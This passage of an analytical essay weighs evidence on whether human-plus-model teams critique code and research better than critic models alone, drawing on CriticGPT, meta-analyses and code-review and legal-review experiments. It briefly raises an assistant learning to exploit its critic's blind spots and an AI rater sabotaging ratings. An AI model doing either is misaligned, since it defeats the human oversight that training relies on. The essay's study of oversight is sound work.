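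CriticGPT alone was as comprehensive as the team, and the unassisted person made fewer false claims than the team did. Since the team didn't beat both of its members on either measure, the case that they complement each other has to rest on the two measures together.

McAleese and colleagues make that case with a graph. One axis shows how comprehensive a critic's output is, and the other shows how well it avoids nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Each setting of the length modifier gives one point for CriticGPT. Longer critiques are more comprehensive but contain more false claims, so the points form a curve. This curve is the model-only frontier, the best combinations the researchers could get from a model without human help, and the team's point lies beyond it.

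The paper describes this result in two ways that seem to conflict. Its introduction says the teams write more comprehensive critiques than the model-only frontier, while a later caption says that teams do not increase comprehensiveness. Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose CriticGPT's long critiques are comprehensive 60% of the time and contain a false claim 35% of the time, while its short critiques are comprehensive 50% of the time and contain a false claim 25% of the time. If a team's critiques are comprehensive 60% of the time and contain a false claim 25% of the time, they are no more comprehensive than the long critiques but contain false claims less often. They are also more comprehensive than the short critiques, which contain false claims just as often.

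The graph shows that the teams' critiques reduced false claims without losing coverage. The simplest objection to the teams is that anyone can reduce false claims by asking the model for a shorter critique, but the shorter critiques lose coverage.

The teams' intermediate rate of false claims is significant because they also kept the model's coverage. Giving half the answers to unassisted people and half to CriticGPT would also produce an intermediate rate, but the critiques would be less comprehensive on average than CriticGPT's. The teams avoided that loss, presumably because each person worked from the model's list and could remove a false claim without losing the true one next to it.

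This is fairly strong evidence that people were improving the critiques, but the graph uses only Human Detected Bugs, the set that is easier for people. The frontier also comes from only one model and one search procedure. A better reward model could move it outwards past the team's point, unless the team also improved.

### What the 60% figure means

The study's table of overall preference results gives 69% intervals, about one standard error on either side of the estimate. The last column here converts them to the more familiar 95% intervals.

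| Comparison on Human Detected Bugs | Win rate | 69% interval | 95% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against person alone | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 | 58 to 67 |
| Team against person alone | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 | 56 to 65 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 | 57 to 69 |

Both CriticGPT and the team clearly beat the unassisted person, since equally good critics would each win 50% of the time. The table has no row comparing the team with CriticGPT, the comparison that matters most for the view that teams beat the model.

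The Elo formula gives a rough estimate for that row. CriticGPT's win rate of 62.8% against people corresponds to a lead of 91 points, and the team's 60.4% to a lead of 73. If those leads are comparable, the team is 18 points behind CriticGPT and should win about 47% of their contests. If the two estimates are also independent, the intervals in the table allow anything from about 41% to 54%. So the table is compatible with a small advantage for either side, and it provides no evidence that raters preferred the team's critiques to the model's.

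The instructions told raters to favour accurate and concise critiques, and the teams' critiques had fewer false claims at the same coverage, so one might have expected them to beat unassisted people's critiques by more than CriticGPT's did. Perhaps the raters cared less about a few false claims than the instructions asked, or perhaps the contractors' editing made the critiques worse in some other way. The difference between 62.8% and 60.4% is also small enough to be due to chance.

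Some press reports misunderstood the team's win rate. In its announcement, OpenAI said that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". MSPoweruser's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 human reviewers aided by CriticGPT outperform non-AI counterparts* turned this into a 60% improvement in the trainers' performance. Further down the announcement, OpenAI explained that a second trainer, picked at random, preferred the team's critique to the unassisted person's in more than 60% of cases. An even split would be 50%. The team won about 60 comparisons out of 100 and lost about 40, counting each tie as half a win.

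A win rate also doesn't measure how much better one critique is than another. If every team critique were only slightly better than its rival and raters always noticed, the team would still win 100% of the time.

Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT* made a different mistake by reporting that teams write better reviews than either people or AI alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those written by people alone, but the published results don't show that the teams' critiques were better overall than the model's, only that they contained fewer false claims.

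### Editing the file-path critique

The file-path example from earlier shows what removing false claims involves. It is a question from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues. Only 12% of participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure solution to it, compared with 29% of those without one. The assistant's code often checked whether the path started with "/safedir" without first resolving where the path led.

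ChatGPT's answer in the CriticGPT study is slightly better than that. It converts the path to a standard form with `abspath`, a function in Python's *os.path* library, before checking how the path starts. According to the library's documentation, the conversion also collapses any ".." ("go up one directory") in the path. A request for "/safedir/../etc/passwords" therefore becomes "/etc/passwords" and fails the check.

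The check still accepts paths in a neighbouring directory such as "/safedir_old". It also ignores symbolic links, which are directory entries that redirect to another file. If "/safedir" contains a link to a private file outside it, the link's own path starts with "/safedir", so the function opens the private file. Perry and colleagues count an answer as secure only if it stops both ".." and symbolic links, so this one would be partially secure.

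CriticGPT attached comments to four passages of the code.

| CriticGPT's comment | What a good editor would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The check on the start of the path is insecure, because of symbolic links and similar directory names | Keep it and correct the suggested repair | Both problems are real, but the repair solves only one |
| Opening files only for reading ignores uses that need writing | Delete it | The task never asks for writing, and reading only is the safer choice |
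| The error messages could reveal sensitive details, and the code catches errors too broadly | Delete it or replace it with a specific problem | The task gives no sign that anyone untrusted will see the messages |
| "These issues must be addressed" | Delete it | It identifies no problem |

The comment about the path check is the valuable one, but its suggested fix is incomplete. CriticGPT recommends replacing the check with `commonpath`, which finds the longest path that two locations share and compares whole directory names instead of letters. For "/safedir_old/secrets.txt" and "/safedir", the shared part is just "/", so the code would correctly refuse to open the file. But CriticGPT applies `commonpath` to the output of `abspath`, which only rearranges text and doesn't follow links. A programmer who adopted the suggestion as written would still have the problem with symbolic links that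 CriticGPT had just warned about. The editor should tell the programmer to apply `realpath`, which does follow links, to both paths before comparing them.

An editor can easily delete the complaint about reading, but the one about error messages takes more thought because that part of the code has a real, if minor, problem. When the file doesn't exist, the function prints "File not found" and returns nothing, but it doesn't raise an error, so the example at the end of ChatGPT's answer still prints "File accessed successfully". CriticGPT's critique was vague about error handling and didn't mention this. A careful editor who ran the example with a missing file would notice the contradiction and could replace the vague complaint with the specific one.

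Most contractors probably did less than this, since they seldom reworded or added comments. Deletion alone would still help a good deal here, because only the comment about the serious flaw would remain. A team can match the model's coverage this way while making fewer bad criticisms.

But the editor needs to know which comments to delete, and the file-path task is an easy case. In another example from the study, a participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment had written code that encrypts a message. One of CriticGPT's comments was that the code imports an encryption library under the wrong name, which could cause confusion with an outdated library. Another was that the code discards the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message.

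McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this code is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The objection about the tag is sound, since Perry and colleagues mark down answers to this question that don't authenticate the message. The objection about the library's name is therefore the more likely hallucination. But both sound equally expert, and someone who doesn't know the library can't tell from the code which is correct. An editor who distrusts technical claims they don't understand might delete both, including the one that identifies a real security flaw.

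### How far the result extends

The code in the study was short. The altered answers in the training data average about 400 tokens, perhaps forty lines, and 95% are 660 tokens or fewer. McAleese and colleagues say the evaluation included no projects with several files and doesn't represent the AI agents they expected in future. They also didn't study bugs spread over many lines and hard to pin to one passage.

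These limits matter more for the team than for the model. In fifty minutes, a contractor can run a forty-line program and check every comment on it. With a large project, checking one comment might take all fifty minutes, and the contractor would have to accept or delete most of the others without checking them. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that if a task is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the answer correctly.

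The researchers also did not choose their contractors for expertise. Experts would presumably help the team more, by recognising more false claims and finding more bugs the model had missed. They would also do better alone, so the team's lead over unassisted people might shrink while its lead over the model grew. The study doesn't show how large either change would be.

McAleese and colleagues also admit that the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was still quite high. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug. The researchers mostly assume that finding more bugs leads to better training data. When they tested people's judgements directly, on difficult competition programming problems, the critics struggled to help.

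Later critics have changed the comparison. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a code reviewer that can read a whole project and run code. It came with OpenAI's programming models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the project and run code, and training it for code review improved the results further.

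That shifts the model-only frontier in both directions at once. The post reports no experiment in which people edited the new reviewer's comments. If a person's main contribution is to delete false claims, a critic that makes fewer of them leaves the person less to do. But there may still be some work left, because programmers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to only 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and somebody had to decide which ones to act on. The other 47.3% can't all have been false, since a programmer may ignore a true comment that isn't worth the effort.

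## The view that the person adds little once the model is the better critic

An editor who deletes a critic model's false claims is useful as long as the model makes many of them and the editor can recognise them. Sceptics of human-plus-model teams expect editors to become less useful as critic models improve, because editors will have fewer false claims to delete and fewer missed problems to add, and will more often be wrong when they disagree with the model. They expect that laboratories will eventually get better critiques by leaving the person out.

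McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, conclude their paper by predicting that models and critics will keep getting more intelligent, and add, "Human intelligence will not." They meant this as a reason to build tools for human judges, but sceptics can accept the same prediction and expect the judges to contribute less and less.

### Two readings of CriticGPT

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call the results of AI-assisted oversight promising but mixed, and cite the finding that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. The data fit both this summary and that of McAleese and colleagues, who instead stress that teams hallucinated less than the model alone while catching about as many bugs.

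| Comparison in the CriticGPT study | Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Team and person, on comprehensiveness | Team better | Both |
| Team and model, on comprehensiveness | About equal | DeepMind's |
| Team and model, on nitpicks and hallucinated bugs | Team better | OpenAI's |
| Team and model, on both measures together | Team beyond the model-only frontier | OpenAI's |
| Team and model, on overall preference | No direct comparison published | Neither |

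The team passed the test of complementarity if performance includes avoiding false claims, but not if it means only the share of problems caught. Jain and colleagues study fact-checking, where each verdict is right or wrong and a single accuracy figure covers both kinds of error. A critique has no such figure, and judging it by coverage alone ignores the avoidance of false claims, which is what CriticGPT's teams did best. But OpenAI's reading holds only if avoiding false claims is worth fifty minutes of a contractor's time, which its researchers didn't measure.

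Jain and colleagues also write that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, which they call "the default trajectory", there is little rationale for keeping people in most decision-making loops. They want research to prevent this. Their own assisted raters did better than unassisted ones, but outperformed the model only when the model handled the cases where its confidence was high.

### What 106 experiments found

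Sceptics have evidence besides CriticGPT. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measurements from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

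| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … on tasks with fixed options ("decision tasks") | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … on open-ended tasks ("creation tasks") | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

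The sceptics' best evidence comes from separating cases by whether the person or the AI did better alone. Where the AI did better, teams scored about half a standard deviation below the AI alone. In those same cases, teams had an especially large advantage over unassisted people, averaging 0.74 standard deviations. A large improvement over unassisted people is therefore expected when the person is the weaker member, and it doesn't suggest that the person contributes much.

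The overall shortfall of 0.23 depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. A rough calculation from the two subgroup averages gives the same figure if the AI outperformed the person in about 70% of the weighted comparisons. With enough experiments in which the AI was weaker than the person, the average would have been positive. The effects also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

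Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an explanation for the split. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and people who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust it. The paper cites an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy across several tasks. The AI classified 73% of bird pictures correctly, people 81% and the team 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%.

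The hotel result suggests that people must be able to tell which answer is right to improve on the AI, even if they make different errors from it. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). A team that always chose the right answer when either had it would then have beaten the AI by 15 points, but the actual team scored 4 points below the AI.

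Publication bias is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it when they compared teams with their better member, and they would expect any such bias to favour successful teams. They did find signs of it when they compared teams with people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.64 may be too high.

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52) across 54 experiments, which drops to 0.20 without eight outliers. The intervals for the older and newer systems overlap, so this isn't evidence that the shortfall has grown, but it persists with generative AI. The update is provisional. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results, and the researchers' final check covered only 30 papers at each stage.

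### How far critique writing resembles those tasks

Critique writing is open-ended, so it counts as a creation task. Creation tasks make up only about 10% of the 2024 measurements. Teams did significantly better on them than on decision tasks, but their gain of 0.19 over the better of the person or model alone comes from 34 measurements and could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit teams because they combine work that needs human insight with routine work that AI can do at least as well as people.

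But CriticGPT's contractors didn't create much. They mostly decided whether to keep or delete the model's comments, and they had the final say. Teams usually did worse than a stronger AI in a very similar arrangement. What the person does matters more than how the task is classified, and a person who only accepts and rejects AI output is doing a decision task.

Critique teams should have an easier task, in one respect, than people judging whether hotel reviews are fake. Someone shown a prediction that a review is fake has little to check it against, but a criticism of a program names a passage and a fault, and the person can run the code to see whether the fault is there. The 2024 analysis gives only limited support for expecting this to help, since it found that AI explanations made no significant difference to how teams performed. However, people can often test a reported bug, which isn't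 always true of an explanation of a prediction.

Many of the pooled experiments also used a single measure of overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for how serious different kinds of error are.

### Why a stronger critic leaves less room

In the earlier simple model of a team, the person keeps a fraction a of the model's true criticisms and finds a fraction s of the problems it missed. The team's recall exceeds the model's recall r only if s > (1 − a)·r/(1 − r). As r increases, the right-hand side rises slowly at first and then very steeply.

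The table below assumes the same editor as in that example, who keeps 90% of the model's true criticisms and 40% of its false ones, and finds 10% of the problems the model misses. There are 100 real problems, and the model makes 100 criticisms. Only the number of true criticisms changes, from 60 to 75 to 90.

| Model's recall | Share of missed problems needed to match it | Team's recall | Model's F1 | Team's F1 |
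|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The strongest critic finds 90 of 100 problems, but the editor wrongly deletes 9 of its 90 true criticisms. To match the model alone, the editor would have to find 9 of the 10 remaining problems, all of which a very good critic missed. If the model's recall is above 1/(2 − a), where a is the share of true criticisms the editor keeps, the editor could not make up for the deletions even by finding every missed problem. For this editor, that threshold is about 0.91.

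The F1 scores in the last two columns are stronger evidence against teams, because F1 gives credit for removing false claims. The same editor raises the scores of the two weaker critics and lowers the score of the strongest. The strongest critic makes only 10 false claims and the editor deletes 6 of them, so 9 of the editor's 15 deletions are mistakes.

An editor who knew the model was an excellent critic would presumably stop deleting a tenth of its true criticisms. Suppose the editor keeps 99% of them instead. To match the model's recall, the editor then has to find only 9% of the problems the model missed, down from 90%. If the editor finds 10%, the team's recall is 0.901, compared with 0.900 for the model alone. More careful editing therefore avoids the loss of recall, but the person still adds almost nothing to coverage, which is all this view claims.

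The argument holds only if critics approach such levels of recall on the answers people need to check. In the CriticGPT study, larger models missed fewer planted bugs, so there is little doubt that recall is improving. Two studies from 2026 give an idea of how much critics have improved so far.

### Reviews of published science

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists in the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own referees, and the rest from three AI models that read the manuscripts as first submitted, often with data files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence.

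GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of these judgements, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human referee of each paper. This comparison favours the humans, because the researchers picked the best of up to three referees after seeing the ratings. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from that referee's. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported than the best referee's, but the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms, which an editor would still have had to remove.

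This strongly supports the premise that models can be better critics than qualified people, but it supports the conclusion that people have little to add much more weakly, because the AI reviews left out most of what the referees said. A single AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human referee's criticisms, about the same as the 25.8% that another human covered. The models may even have had an advantage, since the journals had published these reviews and some could have been in the training data.

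Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms, and they averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. If the composite score is roughly the share of criticisms that pass on all three counts, an AI review contained about 2.5 good criticisms, and a top-rated referee who wrote the average number would have made about 4.2 good ones. If the AI review covered the referee's good and bad criticisms equally often, it missed about 3.1 of the good ones, and adding them would have more than doubled its number of good criticisms.

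The limit of five criticisms favours people in this calculation. A model allowed to write thirty would surely cover more of the referees' points, though it would probably also make more false claims. Still, 27% is far below the recall of 0.9 that the sceptical argument depends on. That target may not even be meaningful for scientific papers, because two competent referees raise largely different objections and nobody has a full list of a paper's flaws.

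Kim and colleagues also built an automated benchmark from the scientists' judgements. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest F1 of the newer models they report, at 50.5%.

### Planted flaws in research proposals

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models notice flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. They took experiments from well-regarded conference papers, wrote each one up as a proposal, and made a second version with one methodological flaw. The proposals are about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. A model sees both versions and must choose the sounder one. It gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the versions shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%.

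Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and a third is in its fellowship programme. When models failed, they often chose the flawed proposal because it seemed more specific, open or conventional. In one case a model identified an information leak in a design but chose that design anyway because it disclosed the leak.

The 77.9% figure is not an estimate of r, because the models only choose between two proposals and don't write critiques. Seeing two nearly identical texts also makes the flaw easier to find than it would be in a single proposal. But Ebadian and colleagues removed the items that a panel of models found easy, which lowers the scores.

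Some of the apparent failures are probably also errors in the test. The researchers estimate that 86% of the items are valid (interval 81% to 91%). Opus 5 failed on about 9% of the valid items if it was marked wrong on every invalid one, and on about 26% if it was marked right on all of them. Even the lower figure leaves flaws for a person to find, at least on items chosen for difficulty. But the jump from 43% to 77.9% between two versions of the same model line suggests that such gaps can close quickly.

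A person might do little to close the remaining gap in accuracy. Models often chose correctly with the options in one order and incorrectly with the order reversed. When the more capable models chose correctly in only one order, they correctly explained the flaw in more than 86% of cases. Much of the lost accuracy therefore comes from inconsistency. A developer could try to reduce this inconsistency by running the model several times, which is cheaper than hiring an editor.

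Neither study had people edit the models' output, so they give only indirect evidence of how much a team would improve on the model alone. That evidence is how many problems current models miss and how many false claims they make.

### What a weaker critic can still add

Supporters of teams can reply that F1 gives false claims an arbitrary weight. In the table above, the editor working with the weakest critic loses a net 2 true criticisms and removes 24 false ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim is more than a twelfth as bad as a missed problem. With the middle critic, the net loss is 5 true criticisms for 15 false ones removed, so a false claim has to be more than a third as bad. With the strongest critic, the net loss is 8 for 6 removed, so a false claim has to be more than about 1.3 times as bad.

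As model critics improve, a human editor remains worthwhile only where false alarms waste a lot of time or money. One example might be a security team that has to stop work for every reported flaw. If a rater can dismiss a false claim in a minute, paying someone to edit a very strong critic's output is probably a waste of money.

The other reply is that a person can be worse than the model on average and still find things it misses. A person who only adds criticisms and deletes nothing has a = 1, so any missed problem they find raises the team's recall, however good the model is. The benefit depends on how much the person's errors differ from the model's. In the reviews of scientific papers, a separate measure of similarity found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped 21.0% of the time and pairs of human referees only 3.1%. A second model is therefore likely to repeat more of the first one's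 criticisms than a second person would.

Kim and colleagues also list 16 recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers that the human referees didn't share. Three of them account for most of the incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over long papers and supplements, and overstating minor issues. A specialist could quickly correct mistakes of the first kind, but a contractor with general experience might not recognise them, so the case for keeping a person in the team increasingly depends on that person being an expert.

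Jain and colleagues point out that an assistant in training may learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. If a critic model alone supplies the reward, the assistant can learn to make the errors that the critic overlooks. A critic with a recall of 0.9 on ordinary answers could then do much worse on answers from an assistant trained against it. A judge that combines a person and a model may be harder to exploit because their weaknesses differ, though the assistant might still learn to make errors that both overlook. Experiments on a fixed set of answers can't detect any such benefit.

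Some reasons for keeping people involved don't depend on the quality of critiques. People's preferences partly define what a good answer is, and a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. These are serious reasons for human oversight, but a sceptic about critique teams can accept both and still expect that adding a person won't improve the average critique.

People might also get better at deciding which criticisms to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants the right answer afterwards. There was tentative evidence that teams given such feedback did better relative to the better of the person and the AI alone. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also received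 feedback and with losses when they didn't. The studies differ in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. Experimenters could easily test this with critiques of code, because if they plant the bugs themselves, they can tell editors immediately when a deleted criticism was true.

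## The view that suggestions make people check less: accepted errors and missed ones

The sceptics in the last section mostly assume that the editor's abilities stay fixed while the critic model improves. But a model's critique may also change how the editor works. An editor who starts from a long, confidently worded list of problems may keep some that don't exist and may never look for the ones it leaves out, though the finished critique will still look thorough.

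Researchers use "over-reliance" for both keeping a model's false criticisms and ceasing to search for bugs it missed, but the two failures need different evidence. Ceasing to search lowers s in the earlier formula for team recall, a·r + s·(1 − r). Keeping false criticisms raises f, which isn't in the formula, so an experiment that only counts known bugs can't detect it. A person can also show one failure without the other. An editor who checks every suggestion carefully and then submits the form without searching further has a low f and a low s, while one who accepts the whole list in a minute and then reads the code from top to bottom has a high f and may have a high s.

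### Where code reviewers looked

The most direct evidence on searching comes from professional programmers. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, review small programs. The programs were Java and Python versions of six projects, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and tic-tac-toe, and ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers injected 48 issues into these 12 programs, none as obvious as a crash. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code, but about a fifth of the Java issues and a third of the Python issues were functional defects.

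The researchers asked each developer for three reviews, one under each of three conditions:

- **No help.** The developer wrote the review from scratch.
- **A ChatGPT review.** The developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could delete, reword or add comments, much as CriticGPT's contractors did.
- **A complete review.** The developer started from a review that listed every injected issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that a tool had generated it. It simulates a future critic that misses nothing important.

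Some developers didn't finish, so the analysis uses 72 reviews, 24 for each condition, on matched programs.

| | No help | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Injected issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
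| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues than developers without help but found no more of the injected ones. ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the injected issues on average, and the developers found almost none of the rest. ChatGPT missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

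These figures can be used to estimate s. If the developers kept every injected issue that ChatGPT had listed, then 0.50 = 0.42 + s × 0.58, and s is 14%. If they kept only 89%, the average share of ChatGPT's issues that survived in the final reviews, s is 22%. Both values are approximate because the calculation mixes a median with a mean, but they are far below the 50% of issues that developers found without help.

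Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the automated review biased the developers, but s may also be low because ChatGPT and the developers find the same easy issues. Suppose that developers working alone would have found everything ChatGPT listed. Of every 100 injected issues, they would then find the 42 that ChatGPT listed and 8 of the 58 it missed, which also makes s equal to 14%. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to count how many of ChatGPT's missed issues the unassisted developers found in the same programs. This should be possible, since the study's data are public.

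The places where developers commented are better evidence of bias. A typical review covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions, but the unassisted developers commented on 484 different lines in total, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on only 371. In the Java program for converting numbers, three unassisted developers raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two mentioned. Three developers with ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues. Some of this overlap is automatic, since people who start with identical comments and keep most of them will comment on the same lines.

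The developers with ChatGPT's review also added only 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 from those working alone. As in the 2022 summary experiment, part of the drop is harmless. The developers hadn't stopped looking altogether, since those with the complete review added 5.6 issues to a list that already contained every injected one.

Developers with an automated review took longer on average than those without one, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if they were doing less work, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote theirs from scratch. The suggestions seem to have led people to spend more time reading and verifying comments and less time adding their own observations. They didn't make people noticeably more confident, since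 the small differences in confidence could be chance.

Most of the extra issues were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3. The injected issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only modestly, but the result fits the summary experiment of 2022, in which minor criticisms increased the most. In one typical low-severity comment, ChatGPT praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to explain it.

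The study provides little evidence about how often developers accept false issues. It reports how many of ChatGPT's issues they kept, but not how many of those were false. The complete review contained no false issues, so it can't show whether developers would have rejected them.

The study is also small, and the researchers warn that it may lack statistical power. They estimate that ChatGPT's review has almost no effect on the odds of finding an injected issue, with a standard error of 0.351 on the logarithmic scale. If developers would find an issue half the time without help, the 95% interval for finding it with ChatGPT's review runs from about 33% to 66%. The study therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit or serious harm.

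In an earlier experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, Spadini and colleagues had 85 participants review code, some of whom could see existing comments from other reviewers. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. Another cited experiment found that reviewers are more likely to catch bugs in the files they inspect first. Reviewers' attention is therefore uneven even without a model, and suggestions can improve it or make it worse depending on which code they direct reviewers to.

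The critic's strength probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI's results. McAleese and colleagues found that even ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than their contractors. In the code-review experiment, which used longer programs and professional developers, ChatGPT listed fewer injected issues than the developers found alone, so its review offered them less help and just as much distraction.

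### Following a wrong recommendation

The largest of these experiments on the other failure, accepting the model's errors, concerns legal cases. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Before granting one in a debt-collection case, the Superior Court of Los Angeles has to check the creditor's papers against a list of requirements, and its staff have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages that support each recommendation, so that users can check it.

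The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups completed 204 reviews. The correct answers were the majority view of three research assistants who had annotated each case.

The students answered yes or no to a fixed list of legal requirements, so unlike people writing critiques, they didn't have to work out what might be wrong. A wrong "not satisfied" is like a hallucinated bug, and a wrong "satisfied" is like a missed one. But this assistant makes a recommendation on every requirement, which the user can check, whereas a critic model gives no sign of the problems it has missed.

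| Requirement | Person | Assistant | Team | Reviews with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% | 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 6 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 0 |
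| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 18 |

Averaged over the seven requirements, unassisted students were right 88% of the time, the assistant 93% and the team 94%. The team beat the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues say they haven't shown that lead to be statistically significant. The team's gain over unassisted students was significant. Students with the assistant also spent about 26% less time on each requirement.

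Most of the cases were valid, so someone who marked every requirement as satisfied without reading anything would also have been right about 94% of the time. The students' rejections are therefore more informative than their overall accuracy. The published precision and recall for the five requirements with defects imply that unassisted students caught about 67 of 89 defects and assisted students about 75. Wrong rejections fell from roughly 130 without assistance to 70 with it. If a rejection counts as a criticism, the team found more real problems than people alone and made about half as many false claims. This is good evidence against the idea that help just makes people careless.

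Some over-reliance remained. The researchers counted a case as over-reliance when the assistant was wrong and an assisted student followed its recommendation, but an unassisted student had been right. They counted a case as what they call appropriate reliance when the assistant was right and an assisted student agreed with it, but an unassisted student had been wrong. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unassisted students tended to avoid slightly more of them.

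The number of affected cases was small for every requirement, and different students reviewed each case with and without help. If two students are each right 80% of the time, the unassisted one will be right and the assisted one wrong in 16% of cases by chance, so only a consistent difference between the groups is evidence of over-reliance. The trend appeared across requirements, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of the harm.

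The two kinds of reliance determine whether a team gains overall. If the assistant is right in a share m of cases, then

team's gain over the person = m × (improvement where the assistant is right) − (1 − m) × (loss where it is wrong)

For the date of last payment, the assistant was right 87% of the time (m = 0.87) and the team gained 10 points. Suppose, for illustration, that following wrong recommendations lowered students' accuracy by 30 points in the cases where the assistant was wrong. That would lower overall accuracy by 0.13 × 30, or about 4 points. Students must then have gained about 16 points where the assistant was right. If both effects stayed the same, the losses would outweigh the gains only if the assistant were right less than about 65% of the time.

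### Noticing an error and acting on it

A third experiment planted errors in a model's output to see whether people would notice them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored the videos without help. They then saw a model's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the model's scores by at least two points but told participants only that the model could be wrong.

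The experts agreed less with the 26 planted errors than with 80 scores that were close to the reference score. Their agreement ratings separated the two groups with an ROC AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen planted error would get a lower rating than a randomly chosen score from the other group 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

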